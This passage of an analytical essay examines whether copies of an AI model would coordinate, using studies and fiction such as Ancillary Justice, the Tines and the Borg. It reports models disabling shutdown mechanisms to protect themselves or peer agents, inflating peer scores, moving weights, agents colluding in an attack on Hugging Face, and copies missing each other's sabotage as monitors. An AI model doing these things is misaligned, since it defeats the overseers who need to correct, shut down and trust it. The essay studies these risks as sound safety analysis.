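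Models have also protected other AI systems from shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models jobs at a fictional company. Each model had to assess another agent or manage the files that held that agent's weights, and doing the job properly would have led to the agent's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, but all seven sometimes tried. They inflated the agent's scores, switched off the shutdown mechanism or moved the agent's weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash switched off the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the company's files described a good working relationship with the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly and refused to do the job.

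The presence of another agent also made some models more likely to act to preserve themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with another agent and in 1% of trials when it was alone.

A later replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, suggests an explanation for this behavior other than solidarity among AIs. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, though Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. Models may be reluctant to harm anyone they have worked with, or may be acting out a story about loyal colleagues. Either tendency would be a problem for a company that uses one agent to supervise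 another, but neither would make copies of a model take each other's side against people.

### Goals about the world and goals about oneself

Whether the agents had conflicting goals explains these results better than whether they shared weights. A price agreement makes every seller richer, and the agents on the July 2026 message board could share what they learned about the grader without losing anything. But the program in Anthropic's experiment could not be written in both Rust and TypeScript, so an agent could finish its job only if the other two failed.

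Copies with identical weights can have such conflicts because a goal can refer to whoever has it. Suppose training disposes every copy of a model to finish the task its own user has set. Every copy then has the same goal in one sense, just as all the runners in a race want to win and are rivals because of it.

Copies of a model that share a goal about the world, rather than about themselves, would be allies even if they had never exchanged a message. If two copies both want a library's catalogue to be complete and only one server is left to run on, it does not matter to either which of them stays on to finish the job. One could delete itself without giving up anything it cares about. If each instead wanted to keep itself running, they would have a reason to fight over the server.

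A goal about the world gives copies a reason to act together only if they share it. The Rust agent's goal, that the program should be in Rust, was also about the world, but it gave that agent no common ground with one that wanted TypeScript. Today's agents get most of their goals from their instructions, which differ between users.

An AI instance that cares only about itself might resist its owner, but it has no reason to take risks for 317 million other instances. An AI's desire for its own survival is therefore less useful for a takeover than it first appears. A goal about the world that training has built into the weights is more dangerous, because every copy would have that goal, whatever its job.

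### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Even copies that care only about themselves might cooperate if each reasoned about how alike they are. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without communicating. Each cell in the table below gives the agent's payoff and then its copy's.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
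|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent gets more by defecting, whatever the copy does. But if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

Suppose the copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability *p*. *Evidential* reasoning treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the copy's. If the agent cooperates, the copy probably has too, so cooperation is worth 3*p* on average. If it defects, the copy has probably defected, and defection is worth 1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperation is better when

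3*p* > 5 − 4*p*, or *p* > 5/7,

which is about 71%. At 90%, for instance, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

An agent using *causal* reasoning considers only what its choice will bring about. The copy is in another room and the agent cannot influence it, so the copy has some fixed probability *q* of cooperating. Cooperation is worth 3*q*, and defection is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Defection is therefore better by 1 + *q*, even against a perfect copy. A defender of causal reasoning would say that two defectors did badly because each faced another defector, and that neither could have improved its own result by cooperating.

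Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation in *Scientific American* in 1983. He reasoned that if a problem looks the same to every player and all of them are rational, they will all reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that is best when everyone chooses it. He called this *superrationality*. He then had 20 acquaintances play for dollars with the payoffs above. Each made a single choice that counted against all 19 others. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

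His acquaintances were not copies of one another. Yudkowsky and Soares gave the argument a form that suits software in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They argue that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the procedure that produces its decision. Two exact copies in the same situation run the same procedure, so they make the same choice and get either 3 each or 1 each, never 5 and 0. Unlike evidential reasoning, this theory ignores correlations that do not come from the way the decisions are made.

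Real instances rarely face exactly the same situation, because each has its own context and models usually pick their words partly at random. *p* is therefore below 1 and hard to know. A high *p* also helps only agents that reason from it. When Anthropic had Claude agents play the dilemma repeatedly and talk between rounds, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

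Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) suggests that similar AI systems might coordinate without exchanging messages, because a prediction about what one of them will do can give the others a reason to do it. Evidential reasoning does not quite support this. An agent that expects its copy to defect has evidence that it will defect too, but it should still compare the results it would expect from each choice. The prediction could still help copies coordinate. If each copy believes the others will act on a certain date and prefers not to act alone, that date becomes the obvious choice.

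Two other changes to the game also make cooperation sensible for causal reasoners. One is repetition. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another, and that both players cooperate until one defects, after which they defect for good. On average, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and defecting now is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so cooperation is at least as good when *d* is 1/2 or more. Cartels can last for this reason, and the mechanism works even between complete strangers.

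The other is a shared goal about the world. If both copies care only about the total payoff, each values mutual cooperation at 6, one defection at 5 and mutual defection at 2. Cooperating is then better whether the other copy cooperates (6 rather than 5) or defects (5 rather than 2), so the two theories give the same answer for any value of *p*.

### What counts as one AI

A self-interested copy might also help the others if it counted them as itself. It is hard to say whether that would be correct, because "itself" could refer to several things. Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, compares AI systems with Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah. Pando can be counted as thousands of trees, since each trunk can fall without the others, or as one enormous plant, since they all grow from a single root system.

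| What we might call one AI | What holds it together | Number in each run of the coding experiment | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instance | One context and its memory | Three | Closing the session and deleting its notes |
| A model | One set of weights | One | Deleting every copy of the weights |
| A model family | A name and a similar character across versions | One | The developer dropping the whole line |
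| A persona | A character that other weights could also display | One, if all three behaved as the usual Claude | Removing every text that could recreate it |
| The whole system | Shared machines, messages and division of work | One, at war with itself | Cutting the connections |

Kulveit adds a looser possibility, that all the leading models together form a kind of superorganism, since companies train them on similar data in similar ways. He points out that shared assumptions and incentives let European colonisers reshape whole continents without a common plan.

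To show how much depends on how we count the players, Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fight. This is hard because the same brain controls both hands and knows what each is about to do, so the result is closer to choreography than to a fight. He concludes that safety schemes that set AI systems against one another may not work as expected. The comparison fits copies badly if they cannot see each other's contexts. Anthropic's three agents shared only their training and whatever they could find out about each other, and they really fought.

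The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a person chatting with a language model is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of that conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware. He calls such entities "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that he concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, or what it might be like to be such an entity. That is a fair objection to a theory of minds, but it matters less for predicting who will help whom. Chalmers's account counts three agents in the coding experiment, one for each memory, and they behaved as separate agents, each with its own aim and its own beliefs about who was causing trouble.

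We could also identify an agent with its *policy*, the rule that determines what it does given what it has seen. On that view there was only one agent, because any of the instances would probably have fought for Rust if it had received the Rust agent's instructions. Counting this way is better if we want to know what a model might do on other occasions, but to predict what an instance will do next, we need to know its history.

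The memories can also merge or split. If a harness copies an instance's whole context into a second session, the two start with the same past and then diverge. If many instances keep notes in one shared file, each acts on what the others have learned. These instances still share only what they write down, unlike the ship in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, which thinks through many bodies at once.

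Another of Anthropic's tests measured how much gets lost this way. Groups of four copies had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option. Each copy also had facts that the others lacked, and the group needed these to find the right option. After discussion, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single copy with all the facts was right nearly every time. When groups chose wrongly, copies had either kept crucial facts to themselves or given way once the others seemed to agree, much as members of human committees do.

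### When many copies would behave as one actor

Many copies would act together most reliably if training had given them all the same goal about the world and that goal outweighed their separate instructions. They would also need to find each other, or be similar enough for each to predict what the others would do. Finally, they would need a way to settle on one plan, because agents with a common aim can still obstruct each other, as the Claude teams did when they built their game.

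Temporary alliances require much less. The agents need compatible tasks and somewhere to leave messages. The agents that attacked Hugging Face met both conditions, and so did instances of Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Anderson reports that these instances used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs and shared accounts that other agents had created.

Copies of a model can work together productively. Anthropic gave 45 instances of Mythos Preview the same instructions to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and a forum where they could talk. The instances built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for instances that worked separately, but they also used about four times as much text and were free to search more of the code. In the parts that both groups searched, working together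 made little difference to how efficiently they found flaws.

Companies may be training their models to ally more readily. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinator helped teach them to defer to other agents. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers it an important open question how easily an agent will drop its own task for one that a group assigns. Training agents to compete may instead teach them to deceive and exploit each other. Nobody yet knows how developers can balance the two kinds of training to avoid both collusion and conflict.

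Anderson also expects groups of agents to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with a large goal is more likely to get stuck and look for help. The July attack only partly supports this. The agents did look for each other after getting stuck, but their goal remained passing a test.

Karnofsky's scenario requires the more demanding kind of unity, because the copies would be working for rival owners. Suppose one copy guards a bank's network and another breaks in. The guard will report the break-in if the copies put their instructions first, but it may not if they share a deeper goal that the break-in serves. Researchers could test this by checking whether a guard reports intrusions by its own copies as often as intrusions by other models. Until someone finds a difference, the turf war gives some reason to expect that copies with rival jobs will act as rivals.

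### Failing alike without a plan

Copies can also do the same damage at the same time without working together. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". Any two of the 30 agents picked at random would have matched at least 35% of the time, although they could have chosen almost any name. In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission" without any guidance on what to write about.

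Copies of one model can cause harm by making the same decision about a limited resource. Anthropic had agents run jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. No agent meant to block the others, and one agent doing this alone might have caused no trouble.

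Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. But many of them may still encounter the same trigger. Anderson gives the example of a shared code base or a popular website containing something that makes a model misbehave. Every agent that reads it could start misbehaving within a short time, even if the model has no lasting hidden goal. This might look like an uprising from outside, but it would probably be easier to stop than a real one because the agents would not be helping each other. Even so, a power grid or a payment system could fail before anyone worked out the cause.

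Shared flaws also make AIs less reliable at checking one another. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of sabotage 10% of the time. They will all miss it in one case in 1,000 if their mistakes are independent, but in one case in ten if they are copies that miss the same cases. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from another family. Wijk and colleagues faced this problem when they had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of the Hugging Face attackers, some of which ran on the same model.

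## Four fictional distributed minds compared with real AI systems

Copies of one model have to send each other messages, and they can end up working against each other. Science fiction often avoids these difficulties by imagining a single mind spread over many bodies or machines. Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice*, Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* and the television series *Star Trek* all contain such minds. The program in Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* has no real mind, but it also acts through many machines and people.

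### A warship with thousands of bodies

The narrator of *Ancillary Justice* (Leckie, 2013) is *Justice of Toren*, a 2,000-year-old warship of an empire called the Radch. The ship's AI controls thousands of "ancillaries", the bodies of people the empire has captured. It watches a planet from orbit while its ancillaries serve under a lieutenant in a town below, and it uses "I" for both the ship and the ancillaries.

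Leckie's *Ancillary Sword*, the first sequel, describes how the crew makes an ancillary. They thaw a frozen captive and push an implant into the brain, which destroys the captive's identity and connects the body to the ship. The resulting terror and nausea can last more than a week. If they do not fade, the crew destroys the body and thaws another. According to Reactor's *Pushing the Very Limits of Gender, Selfhood, and Tea* (2014), Leckie told readers that the brain is the same one as before and still conscious, but now sees itself as part of the ship.

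The empire's ruler destroys the ship, and only one ancillary escapes. She calls herself Breq and spends the next 19 years in a single body. When she finds an injured officer in the snow, she describes herself as "blind" because she can no longer sense his heartbeat or temperature.

*Resisting the Empire* (Ibragimova, 2021) traces how the separation changes Breq's values. At first, she repeats the empire's view that conquered peoples end up as happy citizens. Living among other cultures changes her mind, and her plan for revenge turns into an attempt to found a fairer republic. Leckie thinks events would have gone differently if another ancillary had survived, and that the ship deliberately chose this one (Bourke, 2014, *Sleeps With Monsters*).

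Real instances also diverge after they separate, and much faster. Anthropic's three Claude agents became enemies within a four-hour run. But nothing they did changed their weights, so their divergence was shallower than Breq's, and closing their sessions and deleting their notes would have undone it.

A real model also depends less on its body, since it behaves much the same on any suitable machine. Its harness is closer to a body, because changing it can change how the model behaves, as OpenAI found in experiments after the Hugging Face attack.

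### A ruler at war with herself

The ruler, Anaander Mianaai, seems better placed than any ship to remain one person. She has thousands of cloned bodies, and in 3,000 years none of them has ever been anyone else. Each brain grew around the implants that link it to the others.

She still splits into two sides, one supporting reforms and a treaty with a powerful alien species and the other opposing them. Both sides secretly board *Justice of Toren* and alter its memory to win its loyalty. SuperSummary's *Ancillary Justice* points out that they give the ship many of the same speeches, word for word. Two copies that sound the same may therefore still be working against each other. Anthropic's agents could also be alike, down to the names they chose for their work.

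The ship's mind also starts to split. One of its units has a false memory of a massacre, and another part of the ship is surprised to hear about it. Biblioklept's *Is identity a matter of fragments held together* quotes Breq looking back and saying "I acted against myself". Instances that share a file of notes could have the same problem, because whoever can edit the file can change what later instances believe about their past. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face began signing their messages cryptographically, which at least makes forgery harder.

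Leckie based this partly on people who had the main connection between the two halves of their brain cut to treat epilepsy. In her essay *Here's how artificial intelligence might really see the world*, she imagines showing a teacup only to the half that cannot speak. The hand it controls picks up a teaspoon. When someone asks why, the speaking half may invent a reason, such as wanting to look at the pattern on the handle, and believe it. Leckie suggests that communication between the parts may be what makes them one self.

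This is a useful warning about AI, because an instance that has to explain what another instance did may give a fluent answer without knowing the reason. But the novel is a better guide to minds than to distributed networks. Leckie told Deeds that she had mostly researched psychology and neurology and had not looked much into distributed networks. In Slaughter's interview *Ann Leckie Chats About Character Development, and Sufficiently Advanced Technology*, she says she made up the constant link that carries thoughts and sensations between the ship and its bodies.

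### Packs that think by sound

Vinge worked out how the minds of his aliens, the Tines of *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), are linked. A single Tine looks like a dog and is not much smarter than one. Four to eight of them together make one person, about as intelligent as a human. The members share thoughts through ultrasound, which air absorbs within a few metres, so a pack that spreads out too far stops being a person. In an essay on the Tor/Forge Blog, Vinge explained that he had planned to use radio until an early reader suggested sound.

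Adding members makes a pack smarter only up to a point. Packs of more than seven are often "dopey", and packs of more than ten are mindless mobs. Two packs also have to keep their distance, because they can hear each other's thoughts and get confused if they come too close.

Sound takes about 9 milliseconds to travel three metres, and a signal in an optical cable travels about 1,800 kilometres in that time. If delay were the only limit, a mind as tightly linked as a Tine pack could stretch across much of a continent.

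Suppose a model is split into 15 pieces on machines that far apart, and each token has to pass through all 15 in turn. The signals would take 15 × 9 = 135 milliseconds per token, limiting the model to about seven tokens a second even if the computing took no time. That is slow, but many times faster than Anthropic's 15 television boxes, which are the closest real equivalent of a pack because each ran one piece of a single model.

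Separate instances are more loosely connected, since they communicate by text and each has to decide what is worth telling the others. Four Tines together are far cleverer than one, but four copies of Claude that had to pool their facts usually did worse than one copy that had all the facts.

A pack can also outlive its members by replacing them. The traveller Peregrine Wickwrackrum loses a member and takes in a survivor from another pack. His name, which combines his members' names, becomes Wickwrackscar, and his character changes somewhat too. The schoolteacher Tyrathect has members that came from a murderous leader called Flenser, and she struggles with their influence. A chatbot's persona can change similarly when a company replaces the model behind it.

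In Publishers Weekly's *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011), Vinge says he expected the Tines' lives to become more complicated once they could use electronics to extend their reach. Language models have had this electronic reach from the start.

### The Blight and its back door

The same novel has a much more powerful mind, the Blight. Human explorers wake it by accident in an archive billions of years old, and it turns whole populations into what Clute (2020), in an introduction to the novel, calls "obscene puppets". The novel does not explain in any detail how the Blight takes control of people, which is the hardest step.

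The novel's Skroderiders are plant-like traders who depend on ancient machines for movement and short-term memory. Through a hidden backdoor in the machines, the Blight can take over any of them, including two who have been loyal friends to the heroes, without having to understand or persuade each one.

This anticipates a real weakness in computer systems. If thousands of companies use the same software, a hidden flaw in it can give an attacker access to all of them. The same would be true of a hidden loyalty trained into a widely used model. The novel goes beyond anything real only when the hijacked machine is part of a living being's mind.

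The heroes defeat the Blight by changing the physics of a large part of the galaxy so that advanced minds can no longer run there. This also wrecks thousands of civilisations and kills trillions. People in the story of Sable face a smaller version of this problem, because the hardware that runs the hostile AI is also used to treat the sick.

In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, Vinge calls the Blight a "bottom feeder" and does not treat it as especially brilliant. It is one of the few superhuman beings that try to make a living on the border between their own region of the galaxy and the others. Another such being could help the humans but does not want to start a fight. Karnofsky's critics might similarly argue that having several rival AI systems protects people only if at least one is willing to intervene.

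### A dead man's program

In Suarez's *Daemon* (2006), the game designer Matthew Sobol dies of brain cancer and leaves behind a program that activates when his obituary appears. It kills two programmers who worked for him and then starts recruiting people. The program has no general intelligence. It watches for events that Sobol expected, such as a particular news story, and responds with steps he prepared.

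It finds some recruits through online games and tests them with tasks. Those who do well get money, status and better equipment. Many see only their own part of the plan. In the sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), members wear glasses that display tasks, ranks and other people's reputations, as if in a game. By then the program has spread through many companies' computer systems, and some of these companies obey it because they fear it will destroy them.

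Of the four works, Suarez's is the closest to anything that existed in 2026, since RentAHuman also let software hire strangers for small jobs. Suarez saw that the recruits don't have to like each other, share a goal or know who is in charge, as long as each trusts the system to pay.

He also assumes that a plan written by one man would keep working for years after his death. Even if each step has a 99% chance of success, a plan with 100 essential steps will work only 37% of the time. Sobol prepared alternatives, which would help, but he could not have prepared for everything.

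A modern agent could revise the plan whenever something went wrong, but it might also abandon the plan. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test dropped what they were doing to join the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Sobol's program will pursue the same aim for as long as it runs. An AI with the program's persistence and a modern agent's flexibility would be more dangerous than either, but nobody has yet shown that an agent can keep to one large aim for years.

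### The Borg

The Borg, who first appeared in *Star Trek* in 1989, capture people, inject them with tiny machines and replace parts of their bodies. Each victim becomes a "drone" that hears the thoughts of all the others and acts as part of the Collective, which gains whatever the victim knew. In "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), the Collective absorbs Captain Picard and uses his knowledge to defeat a fleet.

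His crew recapture him while he is still connected. They use his link to send the attacking ship's drones a command to sleep, and the ship destroys itself. A link that lets every part act at once can also carry a bad command to every part. Many instances of one model have a weaker version of this problem. The same text may mislead all of them, but each has to read it first.

Several later episodes are about drones that lose contact with the Collective. In "I, Borg" (1992), the crew of the *Enterprise* find an injured drone and plan to send him back with a puzzle that would destroy the Collective. They give up the plan after he befriends them, accepts the name Hugh and begins to say "I" instead of "we". In *Star Trek: Voyager*'s "Survival Instinct" (1999), three stranded drones start to remember who they were. A fourth, Seven of Nine, became a drone as a child and has little to remember. She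 panics and forces the others back into the group.

Both episodes assume that the Borg suppress a person without destroying them. Leckie assumes that turning someone into an ancillary does destroy the person, so Breq still has the ship's mind after the ship is gone. People who spread a chatbot's persona are closer to Hugh, because they still have their own minds. For example, the commenter on Lopez's post who described being in something like a trance had already come out of it.

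### Links, memory, aims, bodies and separation

| Mind | Link between parts | Shared memory | Shared aims | Command of a human body | A part that gets cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Justice of Toren* | Constant | Yes, but others can edit it | Yes, until its units drift apart | Almost total, after surgery | Keeps its identity and slowly changes its values |
| Anaander Mianaai | Constant, through implants | Yes, but factions keep secrets | No longer | Total over her clones | Could carry on as her |
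| A pack of Tines | Ultrasound, over a few metres | Yes, spread among its members | Mostly | None | Little smarter than a dog |
| The Blight | Fast, across much of the galaxy | Unclear | Apparently complete | Total, and unexplained | Unclear |
| Sobol's program | Internet and phone | Its own records; recruits see fragments | Fixed for the program, varied for the recruits | None; it pays, rewards and threatens | Recruits are ordinary people again |
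| The Borg | Almost instant | Yes | Yes, by force | Almost total | May recover an earlier self |
| Instances of one model in 2026 | As fast as they can write and read | Only what they save or send | Only where training or instructions agree | None; they can ask, pay or threaten | Depends on where the model runs |

The last row covers separate instances. A single instance running on several chips has a much faster link, but only one context and one task. Fictional minds usually combine the unity of a single instance with the numbers and freedom of many, which nobody could build in 2026.

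The table's last column matters most to people trying to stop an AI. Cutting off a small device infected by the Toronto worm would be like cutting off a limb, because the model ran elsewhere. A machine that holds the full weights is more like Breq, except that disconnecting it doesn't reduce the AI's intelligence and only confines the AI to that machine. One of the 15 television boxes would be even less capable than a lone Tine, because a fifteenth of a model cannot do anything.

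Defenders therefore need to know whether the part they have found depends on a central machine or can run on its own. Destroying a central machine stops every part that depends on it, as often happens in films. It would not stop Palisade's Qwen copies, which carried their own weights from one machine to the next.

### Control of a human body

The ancillaries, the Borg's drones and the Blight's puppets all depend on running a person's body directly, which no AI can do. The nearest technology is the brain implant. Some implants record signals from the areas that control movement or speech so that the person can control a machine. Paralysed people have used them to move a cursor, operate a robotic arm or speak through a computer. Other implants can stimulate the brain to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease or create a sense of touch. Electrical stimulation can also make a muscle move. But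 no implant can make a person walk to a shop and buy something against their will, or replace their memories and aims with someone else's.

Leckie separates these steps in her interview with Slaughter. She thinks it is not completely far-fetched that simple surgery could remove someone's sense of identity, since strokes occasionally do. But she calls convincing the same person that they are a spaceship "currently impossible". Even if that were possible, the ship would still need its fictional link to the body.

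Her novels also suggest that such control may always be incomplete. Some bodies never adjust to becoming ancillaries. When the ruler orders an ancillary to shoot a lieutenant whom the ship loves, it obeys, then shoots the ruler's nearest body. In *Ancillary Sword*, the ruler briefly takes over Tisarwat, a 17-year-old officer. Breq gets the ruler out, but the ruler's memories remain, and Tisarwat "both is and isn't herself", as the review in Strange Horizons puts it.

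An AI can get much of the practical benefit without any of this, for example by paying someone to deliver a parcel. But a hired person can refuse, get lost or open the parcel, so an AI that depends on people has to plan for these possibilities.

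## What fiction can and cannot be evidence for

In "The Best of Both Worlds", the Borg ship destroys itself after the crew of the *Enterprise* sends the Borg a command to sleep. The command works because the writers wanted the *Enterprise* to survive. They could just as easily have made it fail, so the episode is no evidence that a real network of AIs would be easy to defeat. Frightening stories have the same problem, since their writers can decide that the machine will win.

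### An author's choice is not an observation

Eliezer Yudkowsky described this mistake in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), long before he co-wrote the story of Sable. More than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They might point out that building a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They knew the film was fiction but treated it like a case from history, as if the war had happened on another planet.

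Stories are a poor sample of possible futures because they have to be enjoyable. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from Nick Bostrom, humanity suddenly going extinct may be much more likely than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be entertaining to watch. An author also has to commit to one version of events, including which weapon the hero holds, while a forecaster can give one weapon a 30% chance and another 45%.

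Starting from a story also skips most of the work of forecasting. Yudkowsky calls the scenario in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, a "100-bit proposition". Each bit halves the possibilities, so 100 bits pick out one future from about 10³⁰. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has singled out that one without any evidence.

Yudkowsky himself once treated fiction as evidence. Someone had cited a character in a Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers would not make people much smarter. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about someone who had never existed. At most, the character was weak evidence of what Vinge expected.

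How weak depends on how the author came to write the story. A story should change our estimate of a risk only if the author was more likely to write it in a world where the risk is real:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the story if the risk is real ÷ chance of the story if it is not)

Suppose we put the probability that a risk is real at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then read a thriller about it. If the author would have written the thriller whether or not the risk was real, we should stay at 5%. If the author knows the field well and was 1.2 times as likely to write it if the risk was real, we should move to about 6%.

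The same formula applies when people dismiss a risk because it "sounds like *The Terminator*". The film could lower the 5% only if screenwriters preferred dangers that aren't real. Bostrom's example suggests that they prefer unlikely plots, but that is mainly a reason to doubt the film's details, such as time travel and metal skeletons. It gives hardly any reason to doubt that people could lose control of AI in some other way.

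A better objection is that people who warn about AI may have got the idea from films. That would make their warnings weaker evidence, but it would not make the danger any smaller. Researchers have also influenced films. I. J. Good published a paper in 1965 on machines that design better machines, and later advised the makers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

### Why detail makes a story feel likely

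People often find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although adding a detail can never make a story more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their best-known example describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

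They found the same error in forecasts when they asked 245 students in 1982 about disasters in the following year. Some students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their typical answer was 2.2%. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their typical answer was 3.1%.

Experts did no better at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave a 0.47% chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. Yudkowsky notes in another essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean "a suspension without an invasion".

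Added detail seems to make an event feel more likely largely because it suggests a cause. In another test, 58% of people thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two different men, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. Good stories are full of such causal links. "The AI bribes Tom, a guard with gambling debts" feels more likely than "the AI gets help from someone", even though the second includes the first.

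A long plot makes this worse. If an AI has to complete five steps in a row, and has an 80% chance of completing each step if the earlier ones have worked, its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step believable may still think the whole plan would probably succeed.

The calculation goes wrong if we estimate the chance of each step without assuming that the earlier steps worked. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six hurdles, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at an overall chance of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than he first looked, so his estimated chance at the fourth should go up. Similarly, if an AI had already escaped and hidden for a month, we should raise our estimate of its chance at the next step.

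A story also follows only one route, though the AI might have others. With three independent routes like the one above, the chance that at least one works is about 70%, but it falls as the routes share more steps:

| Steps that all three routes share | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One | 64% |
| Two | 57% |
| Three | 49% |
| Four | 41% |
| All five | 33% |

Tversky and Kahneman add that scenarios make a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. After reading one takeover story, someone may therefore overestimate the chance of that plot and underestimate the chance of takeover in general. They may also underrate the small things that could ruin the AI's plan.

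### What an invented case can establish

Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible or help set bounds on its probability. They think it is a mistake to use scenarios as the main way of estimating how likely an outcome is.

An invented case is most useful against a claim that something always or never happens, because one counterexample is enough. Asimov's robots have to protect humans, obey orders and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. In the 1942 story "Runaround", an engineer casually orders an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Because the order is weak and the robot's makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself, the robot circles the pool at the distance where obedience and self-protection balance, while the people who need the selenium wait. Without any evidence about real robots, the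 story shows that sensible rules may not work well together.

Scientists have used invented cases in the same way. Without running an experiment, Galileo found a contradiction in the idea that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. He imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If the idea were true, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair weighs more than either stone, so it should also fall faster than the heavy one alone.

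Philosophers disagree about why thought experiments work. James Robert Brown believes that a few of them let us grasp laws of nature directly. John Norton regards thought experiments as ordinary arguments with picturesque details, so they are only as reliable as the argument. Norton's view is the safer one to apply to fiction. If no argument remains once we remove the characters and scenery, the story may still be good, but it has not established anything.

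Daniel Dennett, who called thought experiments "intuition pumps", recommended changing the details to see whether the conclusion still holds. For example, we could give the defenders in the story of Sable an equally capable AI, or make the Borg's link slower. If a small change reverses the ending, the ending probably depended on the detail we changed.

A story can also seem coherent when its events are impossible. Vinge can write that the Blight controls people's bodies without working out how, and a reader can enjoy a time-travel plot without noticing that it contradicts itself. A story's apparent coherence is therefore fairly weak evidence that its events could happen.

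Planners also use scenarios to think about a decision before they have to make it. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and colleagues at the oil company Shell wrote scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices rose sharply. When this happened in 1973, Shell's managers had already considered what they might do. The example is famous partly because it turned out well. Companies rarely publicise scenarios that didn't help, so we can't judge from Shell's success how often the method works.

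### Scenarios that can turn out wrong

Some scenario writers want readers to find their mistakes. Karnofsky published the inputs to his count of AI copies, so anyone can change them and recalculate. Zhou and Freeman gave a date and a test for their forecast about small models, so others can check it.

In *Daemon*, Suarez anticipated software that hires strangers for small jobs, but he wrote the novel to entertain. A reader in 2006 could not have known which parts he meant as predictions. If we pick out only the parts that came true, almost any long techno-thriller will look prophetic.

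Readers can test a work's predictions if it includes dates, numbers and a list of things that would prove it wrong, and a short story can include these even when a policy paper does not. The story of Sable is somewhere between testable and untestable, because its only prediction is its ending, and we can't safely wait to see whether that comes true.

A useful scenario also makes clear which step matters most. If every version of the story depends on the AI keeping a secret copy of its weights, researchers can study how hard that would be without deciding whether the rest of the plot is realistic.

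### How stories affect what people think

In *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence found that English-language stories tend to give AI a human-like body and to portray its future as either wonderful or terrible. They worried that such stories could misinform public debate and affect research and regulation.

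In a survey published in 2019, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked 1,078 people in Britain about four hopeful and four fearful visions of AI. Only two of the eight made people more excited than concerned. The survey measured reactions to these ideas, so it could not show whether people had got them from fiction.

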